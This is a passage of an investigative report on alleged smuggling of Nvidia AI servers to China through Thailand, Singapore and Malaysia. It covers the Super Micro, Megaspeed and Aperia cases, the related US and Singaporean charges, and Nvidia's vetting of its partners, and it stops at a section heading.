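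The allegation that insiders took part explains much of this record. A director and a regional manager can find out what a compliance department will ask, which an outside smuggler has to guess, and can also argue that a valuable customer has waited long enough. In its guidance on warning signs, BIS assumes that the seller wants to notice them. Prosecutors say the compliance team did notice them, but that colleagues worked against it.

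### OBON and Siam AI

On 8 May 2026, Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON, citing people familiar with the matter. They said some of the servers had gone to Alibaba, the Chinese internet and cloud company, and that it was one of several end customers. Prosecutors named neither OBON nor Alibaba in the March indictment, and US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. The US Attorney's office and BIS declined to comment.

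The evidence is stronger for OBON than for Alibaba. Import records compiled by the platform Big Trade Data show that OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Super Micro paused its shipments to Company-1. They recovered in 2025, climbed sharply in April and May, and had slowed again by August. Any Thai importer might have hurried to beat the May deadline, so the spring peak is weak evidence, but the October drop is harder to explain as coincidence. The records cover goods entering Thailand and don't show who received the servers afterwards, so the claim about Alibaba rests on the anonymous sources.

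An Alibaba spokesperson said that the company has no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or any broker mentioned in the indictment, and that it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Alibaba can lawfully buy some restricted Nvidia chips because BIS has approved sales to it.

OBON is little known outside the technology industry but was well placed to order servers. It was a public partner in Thailand's National AI Strategy and presented itself as a regional provider of cloud computing and supercomputing, according to The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026). In a May 2024 press release, OBON announced a small data centre in Bangkok with Nvidia servers, which it would use to launch a business called Siam AI Cloud.

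Siam AI, the company behind that business, became Thailand's first official Nvidia Cloud Partner. In December 2024 it hosted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at an event on "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country runs on its own data and equipment. How Nvidia vets such partners has since become an issue in Singapore as well.

Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, Siam AI's chief executive and a nephew of the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, used to run OBON, but the current relationship between the two companies is harder to document. He told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star, that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI and so could not comment on the suspicions about OBON. However, OBON still named him as its chief executive in the May 2024 press release, about four months after Siam AI was incorporated, so he seems to have held both posts for at least part of that year.

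That does not implicate Siam AI in what OBON may have done with its servers. Ratanaphon said that Siam AI "is not involved in this" and imports chips for its own use. Siam AI later said in a statement that it is committed to complying with US export and re-export rules. One person familiar with Siam AI's operations told the reporters that the company had obtained servers in Thailand from several suppliers, including OBON. If so, some of OBON's purchases may have stayed in the country, which is another reason not to treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

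OBON has given no public account. The phone number on its website was disconnected, and nobody answered an email. A reporter who went to its registered address found a seven-storey office building whose lobby directory listed Siam AI but not OBON. A building employee confirmed that OBON staff worked there. Siam AI denied sharing an office with OBON.

### The response in Thailand

A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment when the story appeared in May. The case was awkward for the government, which had made OBON a partner in its AI plans. The government may also have few legal options, because Thailand's 2019 law on sensitive exports is aimed at weapons of mass destruction. Re-exporting a commercial server may not break that law even if it breaks American law.

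US officials can cut off a Thai company without a Thai conviction, because BIS can put it on the Entity List. In November 2026 BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a significant risk of diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The seven include the Thai arm of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, but not OBON or Siam AI.

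### Pleas, a new defendant and the trial

Liaw pleaded not guilty in Manhattan on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun also pleaded not guilty at first, but on 8 October he changed his plea to guilty on four counts, which included conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. Obstruction was not among the charges prosecutors announced in March.

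Sun pleaded guilty to a conspiracy to send these servers to China, so part of the prosecutors' account is no longer just an allegation. But jurors generally may not treat one defendant's guilty plea as proof that another is guilty, so prosecutors must still prove separately what Liaw did and knew.

Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The deal may mean that he will testify. Patel (2026) writes in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that this kind of development produces cooperating witnesses. Whether Sun will be one is a guess, but the late date fits, since courts often wait to sentence a cooperating defendant until he has testified.

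Reports conflict on whether Chang has appeared in court. Bloomberg wrote in May that he too had pleaded not guilty. Constantin reported in October that he had not appeared in court, and in December an AFP story in The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), described him as still at large. The later reports are more plausible, because a defendant normally has to come before the court to enter a plea. Chang is a Taiwanese citizen, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan.

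On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment, adding a Chinese citizen, Shuwei Shao, as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the three conspired to divert servers to China for customers including Megaspeed and its clients. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that Shao had coordinated shipments and used his companies to hide who the orders were for. The department alleges that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Officials describe Shao as a fugitive, and he has not answered the charges in court.

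Prosecutors now also say that some of the end customers had ties to the Chinese military. Their March announcement mentioned military uses only as the reason for export controls. If prosecutors can prove these ties, the case will become much more serious, but so far they have published little evidence.

Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) reported that the court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026. According to Patel, the trial has moved to March 2027 because Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. A new defendant and new allegations could delay it again.

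Super Micro says the accused men deceived it. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), published on the day of the first indictment, the company stressed that it was not a defendant. Liaw left the board, the company cut ties with all three men, and its independent directors hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners to help them investigate.

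In May Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said that nobody at the company was involved apart from those named in the indictment. In August the company made the narrower claim that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. After the December indictment, Super Micro repeated that it no longer had any connection with the three men charged in March and said that it had long ago barred dealings with Megaspeed, according to DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026).

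### Taiwan's investigation

Taiwanese authorities, pursuing their own case, detained staff of Super Micro and the Taiwanese computer-hardware company Albatron in 2026. In August, prosecutors indicted nine people over an alleged scheme to export AI servers, and Super Micro's shares fell 4.8% that afternoon, according to Prior (2026), in *Super Micro (NASDAQ*.

It is unclear whether the Taiwanese case involves any of the servers that Super Micro sold to Company-1. Both investigations involve Super Micro servers, and Company-1's servers passed through the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, according to the American account. But Taiwan builds a large share of the world's AI servers, and a second group could have moved different machines along a different route. Because of this uncertainty, the nine indictments do not confirm the American charges, and the servers cannot simply be added to the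 American total.

### Two smaller cases through Thailand

Two other US prosecutions involve Thailand. Both are far smaller, and the alleged organisers were outsiders who had to find a willing seller.

In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The group allegedly bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that handled no real estate. Raymond's electronics business in Alabama allegedly supplied them. According to the indictment, 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100, released in 2020, has a total processing performance of 4,992, just above the control threshold of 4,800.

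The group then allegedly tried to send newer hardware: ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 separate H200s. Law enforcement stopped both shipments. Prosecutors traced about $3.9 million in wire transfers from China that they say paid for the scheme.

In the other case, no servers reached China. In March 2026 prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng, of Hong Kong, and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the three began working together around May 2023. That October English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, claiming to act for a Thai business. The order included 600 servers with a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that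 the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards them.

The deal ran into trouble during the seller's compliance review, when English asked the seller by email to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. In February the chip's manufacturer tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not, and the sale never went through. In April English tried to order 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company and signed another end-user certificate, but that order also failed.

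Investigators later obtained text messages in which the men discussed how much the chips would sell for in China. English wrote "I fake these weeks ago" about company information a seller wanted to see, and Zheng told Kelly not to mention China in a message to possible partners. The messages are strong evidence if authentic, but the charges are unproven. Nvidia has cited the case as evidence that its checks work. They seem to have worked here, although prosecutors didn't file charges until nearly two years after the second order fell through.

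| Case | Hardware | Reported value | Allegedly reached China | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, charged March 2026 | Servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips | About $2.5 billion bought by Company-1 | At least $510 million of servers in a few weeks of 2025 | BIS hold on shipments, August 2025 |
| Florida, charged November 2025 | 400 A100s; ten H100 systems; 50 H200s | $3.9 million in transfers from China | 400 A100s | Law enforcement disrupted the later shipments |
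| Georgia, charged March 2026 | 1,250 servers over two orders | $170 million for the 750 in the larger order | Nothing | Reviews by the seller and the chip's manufacturer |

Company-1's purchases were worth about 15 times as much as the larger Georgia order and more than 600 times the total of the Florida transfers. That Georgia order was still larger than the $100 million in quarterly revenue that first drew attention to Company-1. Three men with no record in the business attempted the order as a single purchase. An email and a failed attempt to contact the customer were enough to end it.

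The same checks would probably not have stopped OBON, if it is Company-1. A reviewer checking the customer would have found a Thai company with staff in a Bangkok office, a data-centre project and a place in the government's AI strategy. To detect a problem, the reviewer would have had to ask where a company with one small data centre was running thousands of servers.

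## Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia until Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed broke export controls, and Singapore's police are investigating the company separately. Neither country has charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The December 2026 indictment in the Super Micro case names Megaspeed as a customer for servers allegedly diverted to China, but not as a defendant.

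### From video games to AI servers

The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of the Chinese games business 7Road, and took the name Megaspeed in March 2023. Its Singapore business filings, summarised by Reuters in *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (AsiaOne, 2026), show $33 million of assets and no revenue in 2023. In 2024 it had $3 billion of assets and $294 million of revenue, and its annual loss grew from $21,283 to $20 million.

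Megaspeed reported spending only $844,555 of cash on investments in 2024, which looks odd because it is far too little to buy $3 billion of servers as long-term equipment. The company may have bought on credit, used customers' deposits or recorded the servers as stock, whose cost appears elsewhere in a cash-flow statement. The figure could also be in thousands of dollars. Investigators will want to know who financed the purchases, because large customer deposits would suggest who the eventual users are.

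Megaspeed's only shareholder is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, which registered in October 2023. A Singaporean, Tan Yong Peng, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. At about the same time Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, reportedly ended eight months as Megaspeed's managing director. Tan is hard to find. For *The Straits Times*, Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, went to the address of another company he owns, Monster Investment. They found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of it. (They spell his name Tan Yong Pong.)

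The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. Megaspeed gained its Singaporean director between those dates. The timing suggests the change may have been a front, but a Chinese owner could also comply with the rule by selling the business.

US investigators are examining Megaspeed's ownership and possible smuggling, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). If Megaspeed's real parent was in China, its suppliers needed a licence for every restricted server they sold it after November 2023, even if they are all still running in Malaysia.

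US and Singaporean officials regarded Alice Huang as the person in charge about 19 months after she reportedly stepped down. The US government called her the chief executive in its account of June 2025, and Singapore described her as "one of the key controllers". Singapore's police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Her control makes the filings a poor guide to who ran the business, though it would not by itself prove that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent.

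Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation in 2023, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). "Creation" must mean the relaunch under the new name, because the legal entity was already eight years old. Megaspeed later advertised itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner offering H100 systems and the newer GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized machine with 72 Blackwell chips.

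TBPN Digest's *Singaporean firm Mega Speed scrutinized by US officials* (2025) attributes some of the company's rise to Alice Huang, a former reporter for Chinese state media who cultivated ties with Nvidia's leadership and with Chinese technology firms. Those firms could lawfully rent restricted chips from Megaspeed in a Malaysian data centre without a US licence, so Megaspeed could have had a legitimate reason to place very large orders.

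### How much Megaspeed bought

Press figures for Megaspeed's purchases range from nearly $2 billion to more than $4.8 billion. TBPN Digest describes the lower figure, from October 2025, as the value of chips allegedly diverted through a Malaysian subsidiary. The higher figure covers "the past two years", according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). US officials have not published a total.

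The company's accounts support the higher figure of $4.8 billion. Megaspeed already had $3 billion of assets in 2024, so if most of that was Nvidia hardware, $2 billion is too low. To reach $4.8 billion by the time Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, Megaspeed would have had to buy another $1.8 billion of hardware in about six months. That is $300 million a month, compared with asset growth of about $250 million a month in 2024. Megaspeed could plausibly have reached the higher figure without any purchases after June 2025, though assets are only a rough guide to spending. It may also have bought Nvidia hardware from resellers after that date.

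At roughly $300,000 for a server with eight H100 chips, $4.8 billion would buy 16,000 servers, or 128,000 chips. They would draw about 160 MW before cooling, a seventh of all the data-centre capacity running in Johor in mid-2026. Some of the money went on newer, more expensive systems, so the number of chips may be lower, but the landlords' electricity bills should still give a fair idea of whether most of them were running.

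All of these are totals for purchases. No official has said how many of the chips, if any, went to China.

### Two governments, one company

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after finding suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Singapore's police and customs service began their own in February 2025. They suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations when buying servers.

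The Ministry of Home Affairs gives the fullest account of the Singapore case in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (2026). The companies bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia without selling any in Singapore. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations.

In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On 24 June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore for an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport to ensure she stayed available, since she did not live in the country.

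The U.S. Department of Justice calls the check an "enforcement action" carried out with Singaporean officers, while Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it voluntary and says it was how Singapore first learned that the United States was interested in Megaspeed. If that is right, the two countries had been investigating the same company for four months without Singapore knowing it. Because the check took place in Singapore and the servers in question had gone on to Malaysia, agents could question people and examine documents but would have had to cross the border to find the hardware.

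Singapore struggled to get evidence from abroad. Police needed records from the places the servers came from and went to, and they asked for information about Super Micro, a supplier relevant to the case. The ministry says Super Micro gave only limited cooperation. Singapore asked US authorities for help on 7 July 2025 and has repeated the request several times since September, with little result. Super Micro says it barred dealings with Megaspeed long ago, so its files should show when the ban began and what it had sold before then.

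The case became public in October 2025, when *The New York Times* reported on Megaspeed. Senator Cotton's office sent a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate the company's "suspicious ownership, affiliations, or ties" to American chip companies. By then, the department had been investigating for at least nine months. Singapore police also confirmed in October that they were looking into suspected breaches of domestic law.

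In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information, barred her from returning and handed back her passport on 26 February. She left that day and is now in China, where investigators from either country would find it hard to question her again. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. According to AsiaOne, Singapore's fraud charges over other server purchases concern an unrelated case.

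### The dispute over Washington's handling

On 9 November 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Commerce had halted its investigation in 2025 and passed it to the Justice Department after a call from Nvidia's general counsel. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, reports that the lawyer told investigators that senior Commerce officials had approved the contact. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) dates the contact to August 2025 and identifies the official the lawyer mentioned as Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS. Commerce officials deny that anyone senior interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia.

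A week later the two departments issued their joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. They confirmed a criminal investigation and said Justice had taken the lead after the June 2025 check, but did not say which reports were wrong. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) had already reported that Commerce paused its work at Justice's request.

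These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Criminal prosecutors often ask a regulator to pause its work so that its interviews don't complicate a future trial, and such a pause doesn't mean anyone suppressed the case. But the statement leaves open whether the lawyer's call came before the Justice Department's request or was related to it. It also doesn't explain why BIS kept Megaspeed off the Entity List for 17 months after the check, even though listing a company requires no conviction.

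Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay. "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," he told CNBC. President Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China.

Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed, with temporary restrictions in the meantime. Lutnick's testimony on chip exports, due on 17 December, will be senators' first chance to question him about the delay amid the Nvidia scandal.

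Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, was spun off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023 and became a major buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported that it had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Megaspeed has said it complies with the law, and Nvidia has said it found no evidence that chips were diverted.

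Singapore investigated Alice Huang over the server declarations but says it never investigated her for espionage. In October 2026 its home affairs ministry rejected a *Wall Street Journal* suggestion that it had looked into her alleged links to Chinese intelligence.

The affair matters for export controls if it led Nvidia to give Megaspeed chips or a status it would have refused another company. The Justice Department is examining the relationship, but nobody has published evidence of such favours. Nvidia did cut Megaspeed off while Jensen Huang was in charge, but only after investigators had asked for its sales records. The board reinstated him less than two weeks after he resigned, once Trump had given assurances that Huang's return posed no threat to national security.

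### The Entity List and Malaysia

On 23 November, hours after Jensen Huang's return, BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. BIS will presume denial of any application to supply them. Bot Mutiny points out that the agency cited a risk of diversion but did not say that any had taken place.

The new entries include Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, as well as Swiftdata and companies with Megaspeed in their names in Thailand and apparently Indonesia. Bot Mutiny places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, and Malaysia's trade ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian. Apex Enterprise Solutions, also listed, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

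Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. The listing lacks a footnote that BIS often uses to extend such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology, and most Nvidia chips are foreign-made. BIS replied that its rules on advanced chips already apply wherever the chips are made. BIS is probably right, since the law firm Morrison Foerster also reads the current rules as applying worldwide.

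The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and four days after the November 2026 licence rule began to apply to chips for the company. It makes licence approval much less likely. Megaspeed does not lose the chips it already has under the listing, but the restrictions also cover ordinary parts and software, which could make its existing servers harder to maintain.

The next day, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven companies, rent them space or provide them with services (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Malaysia is also checking whether chips that Speedmatrix imported left the country lawfully. It began requiring a permit to export American AI chips only in July 2025, so an earlier shipment to China could have violated US law without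 violating that requirement.

The advice to landlords could make the chips harder to track. If data centres turn Speedmatrix away, any servers it still has in Malaysia will have to be moved, and servers are easiest to divert when there is a good reason to move them. Officials would do better to record the serial numbers before anyone disconnects the machines.

### Blackwell chips in Shanghai

On 27 November Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang and Megaspeed (carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). The equipment included a GB300 NVL72 rack, a successor to the GB200 system Megaspeed advertises. Nvidia has lawfully sold weaker Blackwell products in China, but there was no lawful way to get data-centre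 chips as powerful as the GB200 and GB300 into the country.

The evidence comes from documents filed with Chinese regulators in November, in which Shanghai Shuoyao listed the GB300 rack, with its serial number, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found the manufacturer (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*), the Taiwanese company Gigabyte (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

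A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, used servers with GB200 chips to obtain 90 million yuan in lease financing, according to 中财网's *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (2026). The site also had older Nvidia chips, including H200s. The hardware passed through several parties before reaching the site, but its route is unknown.

This is good evidence that restricted hardware reached China. A borrower has little reason to invent a document showing that it has contraband, and the serial number belongs to a real machine. But the borrower is the only source for the location, and the loan is surprisingly large. A GB300 rack sells for very roughly $4 million outside China, so the lender must have valued this one at several times that price or also relied on other security. The H200s are weaker evidence than the Blackwell machines because BIS has approved some H200 sales to China.

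The Shanghai filings are much weaker evidence about Megaspeed's own chips. Nobody has shown publicly that Megaspeed ever owned any of the machines. Server makers delivered the first GB300 racks in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so if Megaspeed ever had this rack, it probably came from another seller. Megaspeed could have bought the GB200 and H200 machines before then, but so could many other customers. In any case, one rack would account for less than a thousandth of the $4.8 billion Megaspeed reportedly spent.

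Investigators could settle the point by tracing the serial numbers. Gigabyte's sales records should show who first bought the rack, and investigators can compare the other machines' numbers with the records they requested from Nvidia in May 2025. A match would directly connect Megaspeed's purchases to Shanghai. For now the connection consists of business ties. Shuoyao describes its dealings with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to Stan, and Nvidia says that all its sales complied with the law at the time.

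In October 2025 Nvidia had defended Megaspeed more directly. A spokesperson said that Nvidia staff had visited several of Megaspeed's sites and found the chips where they were supposed to be, and that Nvidia had no reason to believe any had been diverted. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list four months earlier. It may have been cautious about new sales while believing the old ones were sound. Even if the staff's findings were accurate, the visits could have missed diverted chips that never reached those sites.

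After Jensen Huang's resignation, Megaspeed said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its graphics processors and check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the company also said it welcomed "appropriate scrutiny".

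A census could do much to clear the company if the lawyers match every serial number to a sales record and let BIS repeat the check. A total alone would be much weaker evidence, because Megaspeed is paying for the work and the Super Micro case has shown that labels on boxes can be unreliable.

### How Nvidia vets its partners

Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers such as Gigabyte and Super Micro, so another company often deals with the final customer. Nvidia's partner programme gives it a more direct view of cloud companies and helps them gain credibility with suppliers and lenders. Partner status is not an export licence, and it does not show that Nvidia has checked where a customer's chips end up. Siam AI in Thailand has the same partner status as Megaspeed.

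The four-day approval looks careless now. In 2023 Megaspeed had no revenue and recent ties to China, and four days is hardly enough time to work out who controls a company or inspect a data centre. But in March 2023 a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could still buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence, so Megaspeed's ownership mattered less legally. Nvidia's conduct after November 2023 is more open to criticism. By then the rule had changed, Megaspeed had a new director and a new parent company, and its orders were about to reach billions of dollars. Each of these was a reason to vet the company again from the beginning.

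US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Nvidia's checks seem to have worked in the Georgia case, but the supposed Thai buyer there was unknown to Nvidia and placed a single suspicious order. An approved partner that keeps ordering is much harder to refuse, particularly when it runs a real cloud business.

Nvidia's main known step to tighten controls in 2026 was telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipments to Southeast Asia, according to GameBusiness.jp's *NVIDIA Blackwell搭載AIラックが中国データセンターに設置。アリス・フアン氏に関連する企業* (2026). This should keep new chips away from smugglers, but it also delays honest customers and doesn't help Nvidia distinguish them from smugglers.

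Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), chip exporters must vet customers more thoroughly, investigating any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China and the other arms-embargoed countries. A seller considering Megaspeed today would have to find out who was behind Swiftdata and what authority Alice Huang had, and could not rely solely on Tan's name in the company register.

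## Singapore's fraud charges over Nvidia servers

Singapore police have brought charges in a case over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The case is separate from Megaspeed, where Singapore has charged nobody. It began with three men in February 2025 and had grown to five people and six companies by November 2026. The central allegation is that some of the accused lied to server manufacturers about who would use the machines. One defendant has pleaded not guilty, and no court has reached a verdict.

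### The accused and the charges

Police and customs officers raided premises across Singapore on 26 February 2025 and arrested nine people, according to The Sun's *Singapore charges 3 for fraud reportedly linked to Nvidia chips*. Three of them faced fraud charges the next day. Two of the three, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia, a group of Singapore technology companies. The third was Li Ming, a Chinese citizen who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

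The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, described the case a few days later (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He said the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any foreign government. Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore. The servers then went to Malaysia, but investigators did not know whether they had stayed there. Shanmugam said only that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and other items under US export controls.

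Prosecutors told the court in March 2025 that the case involved about US$390 million, enough to buy about 1,300 eight-chip H100 servers. The authorities have not published the server models or the total number of servers. The court adjourned the case until May and then until August while police sought more information, including from abroad.

In April 2026 police charged a fourth person, Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim. They accused her of conspiring with Wei and Woon to tell Dell that Aperia International would be the end user of servers it bought, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). By then, police had investigated 22 people and companies.

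In July, police filed additional charges that extended the alleged deception to Super Micro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus, and dated it from November 2023 to February 2025 (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). They also charged companies for the first time.

| Accused | Role | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia | Eight of fraud, three of money laundering |
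| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia | Eight of fraud, one of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia | Eight of fraud, one of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | Two of fraud, one of fraudulent trading, two lesser charges |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 of consenting to money laundering by the two companies |
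| Three Aperia companies | Bought servers from manufacturers | Eight of fraud in total |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Dealt with Super Micro | Two of fraud |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Bought servers from Aperia | Six and 35 of money laundering |

Li's first charge sheet accused him of falsely naming Luxuriate Your Life as the end user, according to The Edge Singapore. Police now say he told Super Micro in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that it would keep the servers and lease them to others. This allegation is more precise, because a promise to keep the servers is easier to check. A court might have found "end user" ambiguous, since companies that rent out servers often call themselves that.

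In the largest money laundering charge against the Aperia executives, Wei allegedly used about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a bungalow worth S$55 million (about US$43 million). Police have barred its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. If the sums in the laundering charges do not overlap, the three executives allegedly received about S$43 million (US$33 million) from the scheme. That is less than a tenth of the US$390 million named in court, which would be a plausible margin for a reseller.

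Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026, according to *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026). Li had not indicated a plea by then.

The charges that police have published concern only what the buyers told their suppliers, and Singapore has publicly traced the servers only as far as Malaysia. Hess, like many other reporters, describes the case as one about servers rerouted to China. Press reports also linked the arrests to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which American officials were then investigating. Shanmugam said that the Singapore investigation was independent, and when a reporter asked about DeepSeek, he would not speculate on where the servers had gone after Malaysia.

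### The 917 servers

The fifth person charged was Shi Bingzhe, whom Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes as a Chinese national. Singapore's police brought 41 charges against him on 13 November 2026. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Police allege that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

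The charges are therefore part of the Aperia case and concern the two companies' later purchases of the servers. Police say that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud and that the companies had reasonable grounds to believe this when they acquired them. They accuse Shi of consenting to the purchases as a senior officer. Tom's Hardware calls the servers "smuggled", but police have not charged Shi with smuggling or with lying to a manufacturer.

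If the 917 servers were eight-chip H100 machines, they contained about 7,300 chips, were worth about US$275 million, and could account for most of the sum named in court. Police have not said what Superphi and NJ Global did with the servers. A company with "Financial" in its name may have arranged leases, a common way to pay for servers, or acted as another intermediary.

Each charge carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000 for Shi. For the companies, the maximum fine per charge is S$1 million or twice the value of the benefit, whichever is greater. The average transaction was for 22 servers, worth nearly US$7 million at H100 prices, so the maximum based on the benefit could be more than S$10 million.

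The charges treat the servers as proceeds of fraud, so prosecutors must prove that Aperia committed fraud. If the court accepts that Aperia told its suppliers the truth, the case against Shi will probably fail too. He and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

### What prosecutors must prove

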